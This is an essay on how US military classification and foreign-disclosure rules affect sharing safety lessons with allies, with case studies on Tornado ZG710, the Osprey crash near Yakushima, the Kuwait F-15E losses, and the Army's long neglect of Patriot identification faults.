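Military leaders have complained for years that special access rules keep useful information from their own forces. Space programs got particular attention because the Space Force depends on allies and commercial companies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates decades-old classification policy for space programs* (2024) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a new policy in December 2023, which the Pentagon announced in January.

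According to Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘completely rewrites’ classification policy for secret space programs* (2024), officials now need a technical reason, not just a service's general policy of secrecy, to give a space program special access status. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How DOD’s Overhaul of Space Classification Will Help Operations, Industry, Allies* quotes Space Force chief General Chance Saltzman calling the new policy memo the most significant change in the field in 20 years.

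The new policy is secret. According to C4ISRNET (2024), John Plumb, then the assistant secretary for space policy, told reporters that he wanted to remove outdated limits on sharing information with people who were already cleared. He wasn't very concerned with making things unclassified. Removing those limits could help an engineer who needs another program's findings, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether she can read them.

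The wider rules for special access programs (SAPs) changed in September 2024. Programs with similar technology now belong under the same umbrella where possible, and officials deciding whether someone needs to know something now consider that person's possible role in related programs. A drone and a missile that use the same kind of sensor might now be in separate compartments under the same umbrella, where someone would have a better chance of comparing them. Officials must also review every year whether each program still needs special protection. The Department of the Air Force's *Security Enterprise Governance* (2025) applies the policy in the Air Force and Space Force.

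More recent measures mainly help people get into classified work. Edwards's *Pentagon Unveils Secure Space Network* (2026) describes mobile secure facilities for people who lack one nearby. ExecutiveGov's *SSC’s COMSO Seeks Faster Classified Industry Access via ACES* covers a Space Force effort, begun in October 2026, to guide companies through the approvals they need to work on classified space programs. The effort builds on a trial with 19 companies that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished in 2025. A company must first find a government sponsor that needs its help, so the effort doesn't help an engineer whose potential sponsor has never heard of her.

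Despite these reforms, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg wrote on October 5, 2026, that outdated classification procedures were still "trapping vital data in stovepipes". He ordered a pilot of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which uses AI to help officials classify and declassify documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In the memo, he presented AI as a way to shed "dysfunction" in the existing process, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The Air Force had already told companies that hundreds of officials make original classification decisions with outdated software, make many errors, and often classify too much.

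The pilot is due by early April 2027, though Federal News Network already reported a rollout in November 2026. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. That might shorten one step in the drone engineer's warning, checking that the missile program's guide protects the same facts as her own, but somebody would still have to discover that the missile uses the same navigation unit.

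## Passing a lesson to allies

An American engineer who finds that a navigation unit fails in extreme cold has a harder time sharing the warning if an ally's weapon also uses it. Her British counterpart may hold a clearance and need the warning urgently, but she can't send it to him until someone in the American government decides to release it to Britain, a step officials call foreign disclosure.

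### Who decides what allies may read

Two markings show the result of such a decision. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", keeps a document from every other government, including allies. Officials use it mainly on intelligence. REL TO, short for "releasable to", is followed by a list of country codes, so a document marked for the United States, Britain and Japan can go to Britain and Japan but not to Kuwait. If a secret document has neither marking, officials must still decide whether to release it before it goes abroad.

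Officials make these decisions under the National Disclosure Policy. For each country, it sets the highest classification level they may release in each of eight categories, one of which covers weapons and munitions. Those limits are classified, so outsiders can't look up how much Kuwait may learn about the Patriot. Within the limits, a foreign disclosure officer at a command or program office can approve a release. Releasing anything beyond them requires an exception from a committee that includes several departments.

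Under the policy, a release also has to fit American foreign policy and military security, and the ally must protect the information about as well as the United States would. The United States should gain at least as much as it gives away, and officials should release only what the stated purpose requires. That last condition suits a planned sale better than a safety warning, because an engineer investigating a strange fault often doesn't know which details will matter. The ally also needs American consent to pass the information to a third country. If the Army told Britain about a Patriot fault, Britain could not warn Germany, which operates the weapon, on its own authority.

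How long a release takes depends mostly on who can approve it. An officer with authority over the subject could clear a two-line warning the same day, while an exception that several departments must review can easily take weeks, which may be too long. In 1991, Israel's data on the Patriot's timing error arrived 14 days before the deaths at Dhahran. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy fighter less than two weeks after another battery had shot down a British jet.

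When there is an imminent threat to life, the executive order on classification lets the head of an agency, or someone the head designates, disclose secrets to people who would not normally qualify. They must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. A battery that is firing on friendly jets would surely count as such a threat. A timing error that grows over several days might not look imminent to the official deciding, and the Patriot project office did not think it urgent even for its own crews.

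Secrecy also applies to what allies send back. Under the same order, officials presume that unauthorized disclosure of information a foreign government gave in confidence would damage national security. If an ally shares its radar recordings in confidence, American investigators can use them to find a cause but can't publish them, even if they would not have classified the same recordings from an American radar.

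### NATO's lessons center

NATO runs a permanent center for sharing lessons among its members, the Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre, which opened in Lisbon in 2002. Its staff study exercises and operations, and they manage an online portal where members can post their findings. NATO's procedure for turning an observation into a lesson learned resembles the American one.

Each member decides what to submit, and the center can't make a member change its equipment. That works reasonably well for planning, logistics and command arrangements, where the allies already share doctrine. It works less well for a flaw in one country's missile software, because that country has to release the finding to all the members at once, including some it might not have chosen to tell. The country may prefer to contact only the few governments that have bought the missile.

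NATO members have agreements for sharing safety information about aircraft and missiles and for investigating accidents that involve more than one member. These agreements help most with faults that are not secret, such as a cracked gear or a misleading checklist. Japan and Kuwait, the American allies in two of the cases below, are not in NATO and rely on their own agreements with the United States.

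### What Britain learned about Tornado ZG710

On the night of March 22, 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down ZG710, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, after the battery's computer misclassified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile. Both crew members died. The RAF convened a board of inquiry, and the US Army ran its own investigations. According to McCarthy's (2013) MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, the two sides shared information openly.

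The British board found weaknesses in a front-line American weapon that it could hardly have found without the Army's help. It had the aircraft's flight data recorder and interviews with British and American personnel. It knew that the battery's equipment for sending encrypted IFF challenges had worked throughout, and that the crew had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode. It also knew how the crew had trained and that they had about a minute to decide. It judged that the computer's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad for Iraq.

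The board had no authority over the Patriot. It specifically recommended more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between planners and operators over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command reviewed the report and also recommended a full IFF check on every aircraft after takeoff, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and a fresh look at the doctrine for coordinating airspace.

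McCarthy reports that investigators found after the accident that the Tornado might not warn its crew of certain IFF power failures. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, so the crew probably believed that their aircraft was identifying itself. Britain could correct this fault in its own aircraft without anyone's permission, and an ally flying the same aircraft would have wanted to know about it.

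The British board made the standard recommendation to share information with American partners, but only the US Army could narrow the Patriot's criteria or change its crews' training. Full disclosure to the victim's air force therefore could not by itself prevent another shootdown.

Britain had no Patriots, so the Patriot findings were more useful to the coalition partners that operated 22 of the 62 Patriot fire units in the theater. Their crews might have been using the same broad criteria. The Army's openness with the RAF doesn't show that it was as open with these partners, although it had good reason to be, since their batteries were in the same crowded airspace.

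The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the board's findings in 2004, which was the version most of Parliament and the public could read. It described the criteria as very broad without giving the speeds or angles of descent that would match them. McCarthy could still show from public sources that the battery had relied on a single means of identification, which failed. He could only estimate why the criteria were so broad, and thought the most likely reason was that the Army deploys Patriots worldwide and wants them to recognize many kinds of missile. Readers of the summary could learn what kind of failure had occurred, but could not check later whether the Army had narrowed the criteria enough.

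British officials could not repeat in court everything the Americans had told them. The clearest example is another friendly-fire death in the same war, though it involved no automation. On March 28, 2003, American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a British armored convoy near Basra and killed Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull. The British military had the cockpit recording, and its board of inquiry had used it. In February 2007 the coroner, Andrew Walker, adjourned the inquest because the United States had not agreed to let him play the recording in open court. Days later *The Sun* published it, and the Americans consented. Walker ruled that the killing was unlawful.

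The British military had been able to study that recording for years. The restriction affected the coroner and the family, who wanted to know who was responsible. A public ruling can add outside pressure to fix a problem, but the coroner had no power to change how American pilots identify vehicles.

### Japan and the Osprey

Japan's government was told about an American failure, but its public was not. On November 29, 2023, a US Air Force Osprey crashed off the island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. Japan had a particular interest in the cause because it hosts American Ospreys and is the only country besides the United States that flies the aircraft.

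Japan grounded its own Ospreys and asked the United States to stop flying American ones except for the search. The American Ospreys kept flying, and Japanese officials complained publicly that they had not been given enough explanation. The Pentagon said it was not aware of a formal request. About a week after the crash, the United States grounded its Ospreys worldwide.

The Americans cleared the Osprey to fly again in March 2024. Before flights resumed in Japan, Defense Minister Minoru Kihara said that the Americans had given his ministry unprecedented detail. His ministry told the public that a particular part had failed, that the aircraft's design was sound, and that extra inspections and revised procedures would make it safe to fly. It did not name the part or explain the failure, citing American legal limits on disclosure while the investigation was open. Denny Tamaki, the governor of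 Okinawa, where many American Ospreys are based, objected to the resumption.

The Air Force's accident report, published that August, described a cracked gear in one of the gearboxes and a crew that had kept flying after repeated warnings of metal chips in the oil. Japanese residents under the flight paths had therefore waited about five months for an explanation their government said it already had. The delay was due to a rule about unfinished accident inquiries and had little to do with classification.

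Some evidence suggests that the briefings satisfied the Japanese military. Japan resumed flying its Ospreys soon after the Americans did, with Japanese soldiers aboard, which a ministry with serious doubts would have been reluctant to do. But Japan may have resumed flights despite doubts, because it had spent heavily on the aircraft and did not want a quarrel with its main ally.

Even a detailed briefing to an ally can be incomplete. According to the Navy's 2025 review, the program office did not formally assess the old flaw in the gearbox parts until the month flights resumed. It is not publicly known whether Tokyo heard about that delay. An ally that receives a very detailed account of one gear cannot easily tell whether an assessment of the whole gearbox is unfinished or was never started.

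### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. The first official account came from CENTCOM, the command that runs American operations in the Middle East. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. CENTCOM did not specify whether the missiles that hit the F-15Es came from the ground or from another aircraft.

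Many people first assumed that a Patriot had shot down the jets. Kuwait has several Patriot batteries, and a battery stationed there had shot down the British Tornado 23 years earlier. By the next day, however, people familiar with the episode said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, an American-built fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, also named a Kuwaiti F/A-18. In the version relayed by the Greek news site Newsbomb, in *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, the F/A-18 fired three missiles, one at each jet. Newsbomb added that Reuters could not verify the account, and the same article later attributes the shootdowns to a Patriot.

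The physical evidence suggests that a fighter shot down the F-15Es. Video appears to show one of them falling with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested shots from behind, probably with a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* also found the damage consistent with an attack from the air, but TWZ could not confirm the Journal's report.

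Later accounts became more definite without any new official finding. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (May 2026) reported the F/A-18 explanation as fact, but Laird's opinion article *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* said Kuwaiti operators misread a cluttered radar picture and engaged the jets. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the jets only as destroyed by friendly fire, citing CENTCOM. According to Air Force Times, the research service has no access to classified damage assessments, so its caution doesn't mean that the military lacks an answer.

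No official findings on IFF or data sharing are public, and it is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The former pilot said the normal procedure is to challenge an unknown aircraft by IFF, then identify it by eye if no friendly reply comes back. He said a missing reply would not by itself justify firing, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

At least three explanations are plausible, and different people would need the lesson in each case. If the jets' transponders were off or faulty, American crews and maintainers need it most. If the Kuwaiti fighter sent no challenge, or couldn't read the reply, the problem lies in Kuwait's equipment, codes or training. If the pilot received a wrong identity from a ground radar, through a controller or a data link, the fault may be in a network that several countries use. Automation might have contributed in any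 of these cases, particularly the last, but its role is not established. The pilot, who was flying the day after the drone strike on Port Shuaiba, may simply have made a mistake.

New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the shootdown to the risks of military AI three days after it happened, while conceding that the cause might be software, human error or both. The link was premature because it rested partly on the idea that a Patriot was responsible. The magazine called this the general consensus, even though the F/A-18 reports had already appeared.

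The article describes a way a lesson could reach Kuwait. A retired service member who had worked there said that the United States sends people with its advanced weapons to oversee training, maintenance and support. These advisers could pass on a correction in person, much faster than a formal report could. Kuwait's military said after the shootdown that "joint technical measures were taken", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but it gave no details. The measures could have been anything from new IFF codes to a temporary ban on Kuwaiti fighters in certain airspace. If the statement is accurate, the two militaries acted together within days, long before anyone could publish a cause.

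Oversight has moved more slowly. The Pentagon's inspector general became the lead watchdog for the war only on May 12, according to its first report, *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026), which covers April through June, after the shootdown. In late September, the investigation was still open and public information did not fully explain the misidentification, according to the Brazilian report *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether it has enough information about the war's aircraft losses.

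### Secrets that block a repair

None of these cases shows that an ally was unable to fix a problem because the United States withheld a finding. Britain knew enough to correct the Tornado's warning system. Japan returned its Ospreys to service after a briefing it called unusually full. Too little is public about the Kuwait case to judge. The people known to have gone without information were outsiders, including a coroner, the people of Okinawa and, so far, anyone trying to work out why an F/A-18 would fire at three F-15Es.

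This sample is heavily biased, though, because each failure was a crash or a shootdown that nobody could hide from the ally, which had lost people, fired the missile or watched the aircraft fall into its own waters. Secrecy would do more damage after a failure that an ally never hears about, such as a false track on an American range that a foreign battery with the same software could reproduce. The ally's government would not know to ask about it, and the American disclosure officer might not know that anybody needed to be told.

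How much detail an ally needs also depends on what it does with the weapon. A foreign pilot flying past a battery can manage with a safe route and altitude. A country that operates the same battery needs more, because it has to decide whether its own settings are safe, test them, and perhaps ask for new software. Restrictions on foreign disclosure are more likely to block a repair in that second case. The Army could look for such delays among the 22 coalition Patriot units of 2003 by comparing when each of their governments learned about the broad criteria with when American crews did. A gap of a day or two would suggest that the system worked, while a gap of months would mean that allied crews had kept operating with a known fault while the paperwork was processed.

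## Patriot before and after the 2003 friendly-fire deaths

The US Army already knew about the broad matching criteria that British investigators found after the loss of Tornado ZG710. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's computer could mistake one kind of target for another, and years of exercises had shown that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft often failed. Patriot is therefore an unusually well-documented case of a military that knew about faults in an automated weapon and did not repair them before they caused deaths.

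Much of that record comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot and other air-defense systems for more than 35 years. After the 2003 deaths, his team read the Army's classified inquiry reports, and he described what he could in unclassified papers. He was well placed to know what happened, but he is not neutral, because the papers also describe the Army ignoring his advice.

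### Warnings from 1984 to 2003

Patriot's automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless somebody stops it, came from an older weapon. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the company had adapted the firing logic of Safeguard, an antimissile system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard had to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a missed warhead would do far more harm than a mistaken shot. Patriot works much lower, in crowded and ambiguous airspace.

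Hawley took part in studies of Patriot starting in the late 1970s, and the early ones supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The software could not reliably handle unusual tracks. When the first units received Patriot in January 1984, the Army advised them not to use automatic mode.

That lesson lasted until the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to handle every step of an engagement, so they switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army was very pleased with the weapon. It kept using automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training.

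In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper for the Army's air-defense community at Fort Bliss, Texas, that summarized research on people and automation and applied it to air defense. He also urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, and "got nowhere". Twelve years later, a warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation of the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley did not publish the 1992 version, so outsiders can't check how specific the prediction was. He claims only that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce, not their timing or number.

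*Who Goes There* (1993), a study that a House committee requested from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, also warned about identification. It put friendly fire at 24 percent of American combat deaths in the Gulf War. Most of the military analysts interviewed for it agreed that the problem had received too little attention, especially in land combat. The study called for central coordination among the services. It also noted that most people would hesitate to fire on an aircraft or vehicle just because it failed to answer an identification challenge. Patriot's automatic mode removes that hesitation if the computer has already labeled the target a missile.

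Joint tests in the early 1990s found communications problems when air-defense systems had to distinguish friend from foe, according to Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing. He told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that fixing this "clearly was not a priority" for the equipment's developers. In a 1995 official report, he had attributed part of the trouble to services and weapons using different message formats, terms and methods for matching tracks.

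In a briefing prepared soon after the invasion, analysts at the Army's own lessons center wrote that past exercises and tests in Southwest Asia had positively identified too few aircraft. So many radars had sent identification challenges at once that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders. This problem would probably get worse as more batteries arrived, so a test with a single battery could miss it.

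The evidence that Patriot mislabeled aircraft as missiles is less precise. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that "a series" of operational tests revealed the problem, but gives no dates or error rates. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Later software upgrades did not fully correct the fault. The information also did not reach crew training, tactics or unit procedures, so crews went to Iraq believing the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

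### Three incidents in eleven days

During the invasion, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assignment to attack aircraft. Mislabeling an aircraft as one of these missiles therefore made it a permitted target.

The first such case was the Tornado, which the battery's crew fired on in self-defense on the night of March 22, 2003. The British inquiry estimated that they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure from different points in the engagement, but either way the crew had little time to investigate a label they had been trained to trust.

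Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 fighter. According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had left it running automatically while they took cover. The F-16's pilot thought he was facing an enemy missile battery and destroyed the radar, killing no one. Ding's *Machine Failing* quotes a pilot complaining that Patriots had been locking on to friendly jets regularly. Pilots evidently knew about the hazard from experience, regardless of what they had been told officially.

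Some Patriot units reacted to the Tornado's loss by putting their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status, which gave commanders time to recheck the target.

This precaution failed on April 2. Hawley describes what happened:

1. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars.
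2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to reach ready status fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.
4. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that switches on its own radar seeker near the target and destroys it by direct collision. The seeker found no ballistic missile, but it did find a US Navy F/A-18 nearby.

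The F/A-18's pilot was killed. The crews had changed their procedure within days of the first deaths, but the new one depended on everyone remembering that "ready" now meant "fire", and nobody seems to have checked that they did.

How the radars produced the false track is less certain. Ding explains that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. One of his sources is an analysis that MIT physicist Theodore Postol, who wrote it, called an informed guess. Hawley's account, which draws on his access to the inquiries, supports the general cause but does not give the details.

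An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board used information gathered afterward to judge a decision made in seconds, and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A reprimand may have discouraged other officers from describing their own near misses, though there is no evidence either way.

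The Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, then barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. This made pilots safer, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky Iraq launched no more missiles. Ten years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had noted that rules against friendly fire can become so strict that they lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire.

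### The Defense Science Board's numbers

The Defense Science Board task force's public summary describes both Patriot's success and its mistakes. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The task force judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

The task force identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The first was the poor performance of Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF. The second was the lack of the links that Patriot, Navy ships and radar aircraft needed to share and match their tracks. Commanders tended to assume that this happened routinely, but a battery could be "very much alone". The third was the way Patriot operated. Its largely automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks, and its operators were trained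 to trust the software.

The war was a poor match for such a design. In 30 days there were about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot fire units had observed each flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. The real number is unknown, since most flights did not pass every battery and some passed the same one repeatedly, but the task force also estimated it in the millions.

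The table shows how many wrongful attacks to expect from 2.5 million observations, assuming that mistakes occur independently and each leads to an attack.

| Chance of a mistake per observation | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 50 million | 0.05 | 5% |

A system that was right 999,999 times in a million would therefore probably still have shot down a friendly aircraft. Testing could not have ruled this out either. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 50 million, testers would need about 150 million observations without a mistake, some 60 times as many as in the war. This is a good reason to add separate protections, such as the safe return corridors the task force recommended, instead of trying to perfect one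 piece of equipment. Separate protections help most when they don't share a weakness, so a crew that always accepts the computer's label adds almost no protection.

Hawley looks at friendly fire as a share of Patriot engagements. American Patriot units made 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, killed friendly aircrew. Across 41,000 flights, those two shootdowns come to about one per 20,500 flights. The first rate is much higher because there were so few real missiles to fire at that even a very rare mistake made up a large share of the firings.

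Eleven engagements are too few to show how error-prone Patriot would be in another war. Two of the 11 were friendly fire, which gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 51.8 percent for the friendly-fire rate. The calculation treats the engagements as independent, which they were not, since the batteries shared software and training and the second shootdown followed a change in procedure made after the first. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12 engagements, but that includes the F-16, which attacked a battery that had not fired. Hawley's count of two in 11 is better for judging how often a Patriot firing killed friendly aircrew.

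### Why nobody fixed it

Several explanations could answer the task force's puzzle over why nobody had fixed IFF, and they cover different faults.

An IFF exchange could fail because of the aircraft's transponder, the battery's equipment, the secret codes or the number of radars sending challenges, and different organizations were responsible for each. When the task force spent a day on IFF in February 2004, for example, the listed speakers came from two Navy aviation organizations, the National Security Agency and the Center for Naval Analyses. None came from an Army office, although Army batteries had fired the missiles. Divided responsibility cannot explain the false missile labels, however, because those came from Patriot's own software, which the Army and its contractor could change.

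Government Executive, citing a congressional study, reports that the Pentagon had spent $3 billion since 1991 on improving Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out that identification tends to lose the competition for funding because an identification device does little besides prevent friendly fire, while better radios or navigation help units fight in many ways. Still, lack of money is a weak excuse for failing to warn crews that the computer made mistakes, since a warning costs very little.

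Testing also gave crews too little attention. Hawley writes that Army evaluations treated soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue, alongside maintenance, rather than as part of how well the weapon worked. Developers knew that Patriot misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. When evaluators saw crews struggling, they tended to call it a training problem that somebody could fix later, but most of those problems were never fixed.

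Training made the assumption worse. The lessons center found that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. According to Hawley, crews worked in a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the training for "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

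Ding looks further back, to how the military buys software. Raytheon won a contract to modernize Patriot's software in 1985 and, he argues, followed the waterfall process, which did not involve operators until late in development. Hawley told him that one early Patriot control was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army sent the control to units anyway because it had already paid for the design.

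Ding tests this explanation against two older theories of accidents. Perrow's idea of normal accidents fits the F/A-18 shootdown best, because the false track came from an unexpected interaction between radars. It fits the IFF failures less well, because people had anticipated those. High-reliability theorists would point to inexperienced crews, but Ding doubts that better crews could have done much, given how little time and information they had.

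Ding is probably right about the Tornado, because even an expert would have had only seconds to doubt the label and little else to go on. Hawley's case for more expert crews is stronger for the F/A-18 shootdown, since someone who thoroughly understood the automatic mode would have known that moving the launchers to ready would fire them.

The waterfall process helps to explain why automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. It does less to explain why known errors survived for so long, because the Army upgraded Patriot repeatedly from 1988 and could have included fixes each time, but chose improvements against ballistic missiles. Ding also attributes the poor IFF technology to Raytheon, but the public summary of the Defense Science Board report does not name a manufacturer and describes Mode 4 as a problem that went beyond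 Patriot.

The evidence suggests that the Army knew about Patriot's mistakes but did not make fixing them a priority. It wanted a weapon that could stop ballistic missiles, Patriot appeared to work, and the mistakes had not killed anyone until 2003.

### What secrecy added

Classification did not hide these faults from the people who could repair them. Testers had recorded the false labels, and the program's developers knew about them and were looking for technical fixes. Hawley mentions no security rule that kept anyone from acting.

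The people assessing Patriot had not applied some relevant knowledge that was already public. Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of Patriot human-factors assessments and test reports and found no mention of the accident at Three Mile Island, the shootdown of an Iranian airliner by USS Vincennes or the failure of a $3.5 billion project to automate American air traffic control. Human-factors specialists had openly discussed all three as examples of operators struggling with complex automation.

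Secrecy might have kept Patriot crews from learning about the false labels. Hawley writes that users either were not told about them or were told and did little about it, but he does not say which. If nobody told the crews, classification is a possible but weak explanation, because they worked with classified equipment and needed to know how their own weapon failed. The Army could also have told them that the computer sometimes labeled friendly jets as missiles, and shown them what to check, without revealing the matching criteria.

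After the war, the secret findings reached insiders fairly well. The general in charge of air defense at Fort Bliss read the inquiries' conclusions and asked Hawley's team to investigate further. Hawley quoted unclassified phrases from the board of inquiry in his papers. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007), a guide for officers who run unit training, reproduced two recommendations from the task force's classified report, including one for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A battalion commander without access to the full report could therefore read its main advice on training.

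Secrecy did more to limit outside pressure. In a report published in the first half of 2003, before the Army had released any findings on the incidents, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained in general terms that the Pentagon had not pursued "longstanding" identification needs quickly enough. Senators with access could have asked for identification rates from each exercise, but voters and journalists could not, and without those figures it was hard for them to tell a minor shortcoming from a serious danger.

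The air traffic control project is a rough comparison, because it was civilian and its failure was public. Hawley, citing another scholar's account, says it ended because controllers were reluctant to accept it and test results suggested it might not be reliable enough. This could mean that openness helps a bad test result stop a project. But Patriot's users could not block their system as the controllers did. Air traffic controllers often spend their careers on the same equipment, while the Army moves Patriot operators on before they become fully proficient. The controllers' influence may have mattered more than the publicity.

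The Patriot case supports the view that money and procurement decide what gets fixed, since people with full access to the information left known faults in place. Secrecy may have made it easier to leave them unfixed by keeping error rates out of public debate, but it does not explain the original neglect.

### Repairs after 2003

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the general at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley's team spent the summer and fall reading the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. In October they gave Vane two main recommendations. The Army should redesign the automation and command arrangements so that soldiers, not the computer, decided whether to fire, and it should build more expert crews.

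The task force agreed on both. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) then proposed that, to become more expert, crews should master routine operations and then practice situations in which the automation was wrong. They also predicted several obstacles: too little time in training and in each job, poor teaching methods, and operators with little motivation to become specialists.

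The first big software upgrade after the war, called Post-Deployment Build 6, was supposed to correct many of the problems that had contributed to the shootdowns. The Army tested it with a Patriot unit in 2006. The Army also tried out a fire coordination center, a larger command post that would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van.

Hawley and Mares reported that the unit completed its scheduled training events before the test without reaching the required standard. During the test, dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks, lost network connections and simulated friendly-fire engagements were still common. Test staff kept the test going by rewriting some events to suit what the crews could do, which made the results a poor guide to combat.

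Hawley's team then came under what he calls "enormous pressure" to support releasing the software on the promise of later fixes. The Army's evaluation center concluded that the upgrade required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The request for release still mostly did not address the human-performance problems.

An administrative rule helps explain how the lesson about training could be lost. When a test revealed a fault in equipment, the program manager had to write a "get well" plan and meet a deadline, and the Army's independent evaluator checked progress. No official had to do the same for a fault in training. The evaluator could tell the commands responsible for schools and units about the problem, but believed it had no authority to make them respond.

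Equipment changes went further. After the war, some units kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing, an improvised precaution that had already failed on April 2. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that the Army replaced this precaution with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. If it works as he describes, an order to prepare launchers can no longer cause one to fire by accident. It does not prevent an operator from approving an engagement when the system has misidentified the target.

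Hawley's team also worked with the air-defense school to show the Army what better training might look like. They combined training equipment, new lessons and expert instructors, and tried them with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. The soldiers trained by deliberate practice, working repeatedly on difficult cases and getting detailed feedback. The trial went well, and units became able to acquire the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part.

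After a later Patriot test, the Pentagon's testing director, Michael Gilmore, also wrote that the system's growing complexity required operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". The Army's evaluators had reached almost the same conclusion about the 2006 upgrade. Personnel rules contributed to the problem. Hawley estimated that even basic professional competence takes several years of full-time work, but Army personnel practices moved people on sooner.

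By January 2017, Hawley could list several improvements. The Army had accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong. More people reviewed a decision to fire, trainees practiced situations like those of 2003, and instructors taught them how to question the computer's labels. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and crews still left their jobs before becoming fully proficient. When test events departed from the script, operators still made the kinds of mistakes that had killed aircrew in Iraq.

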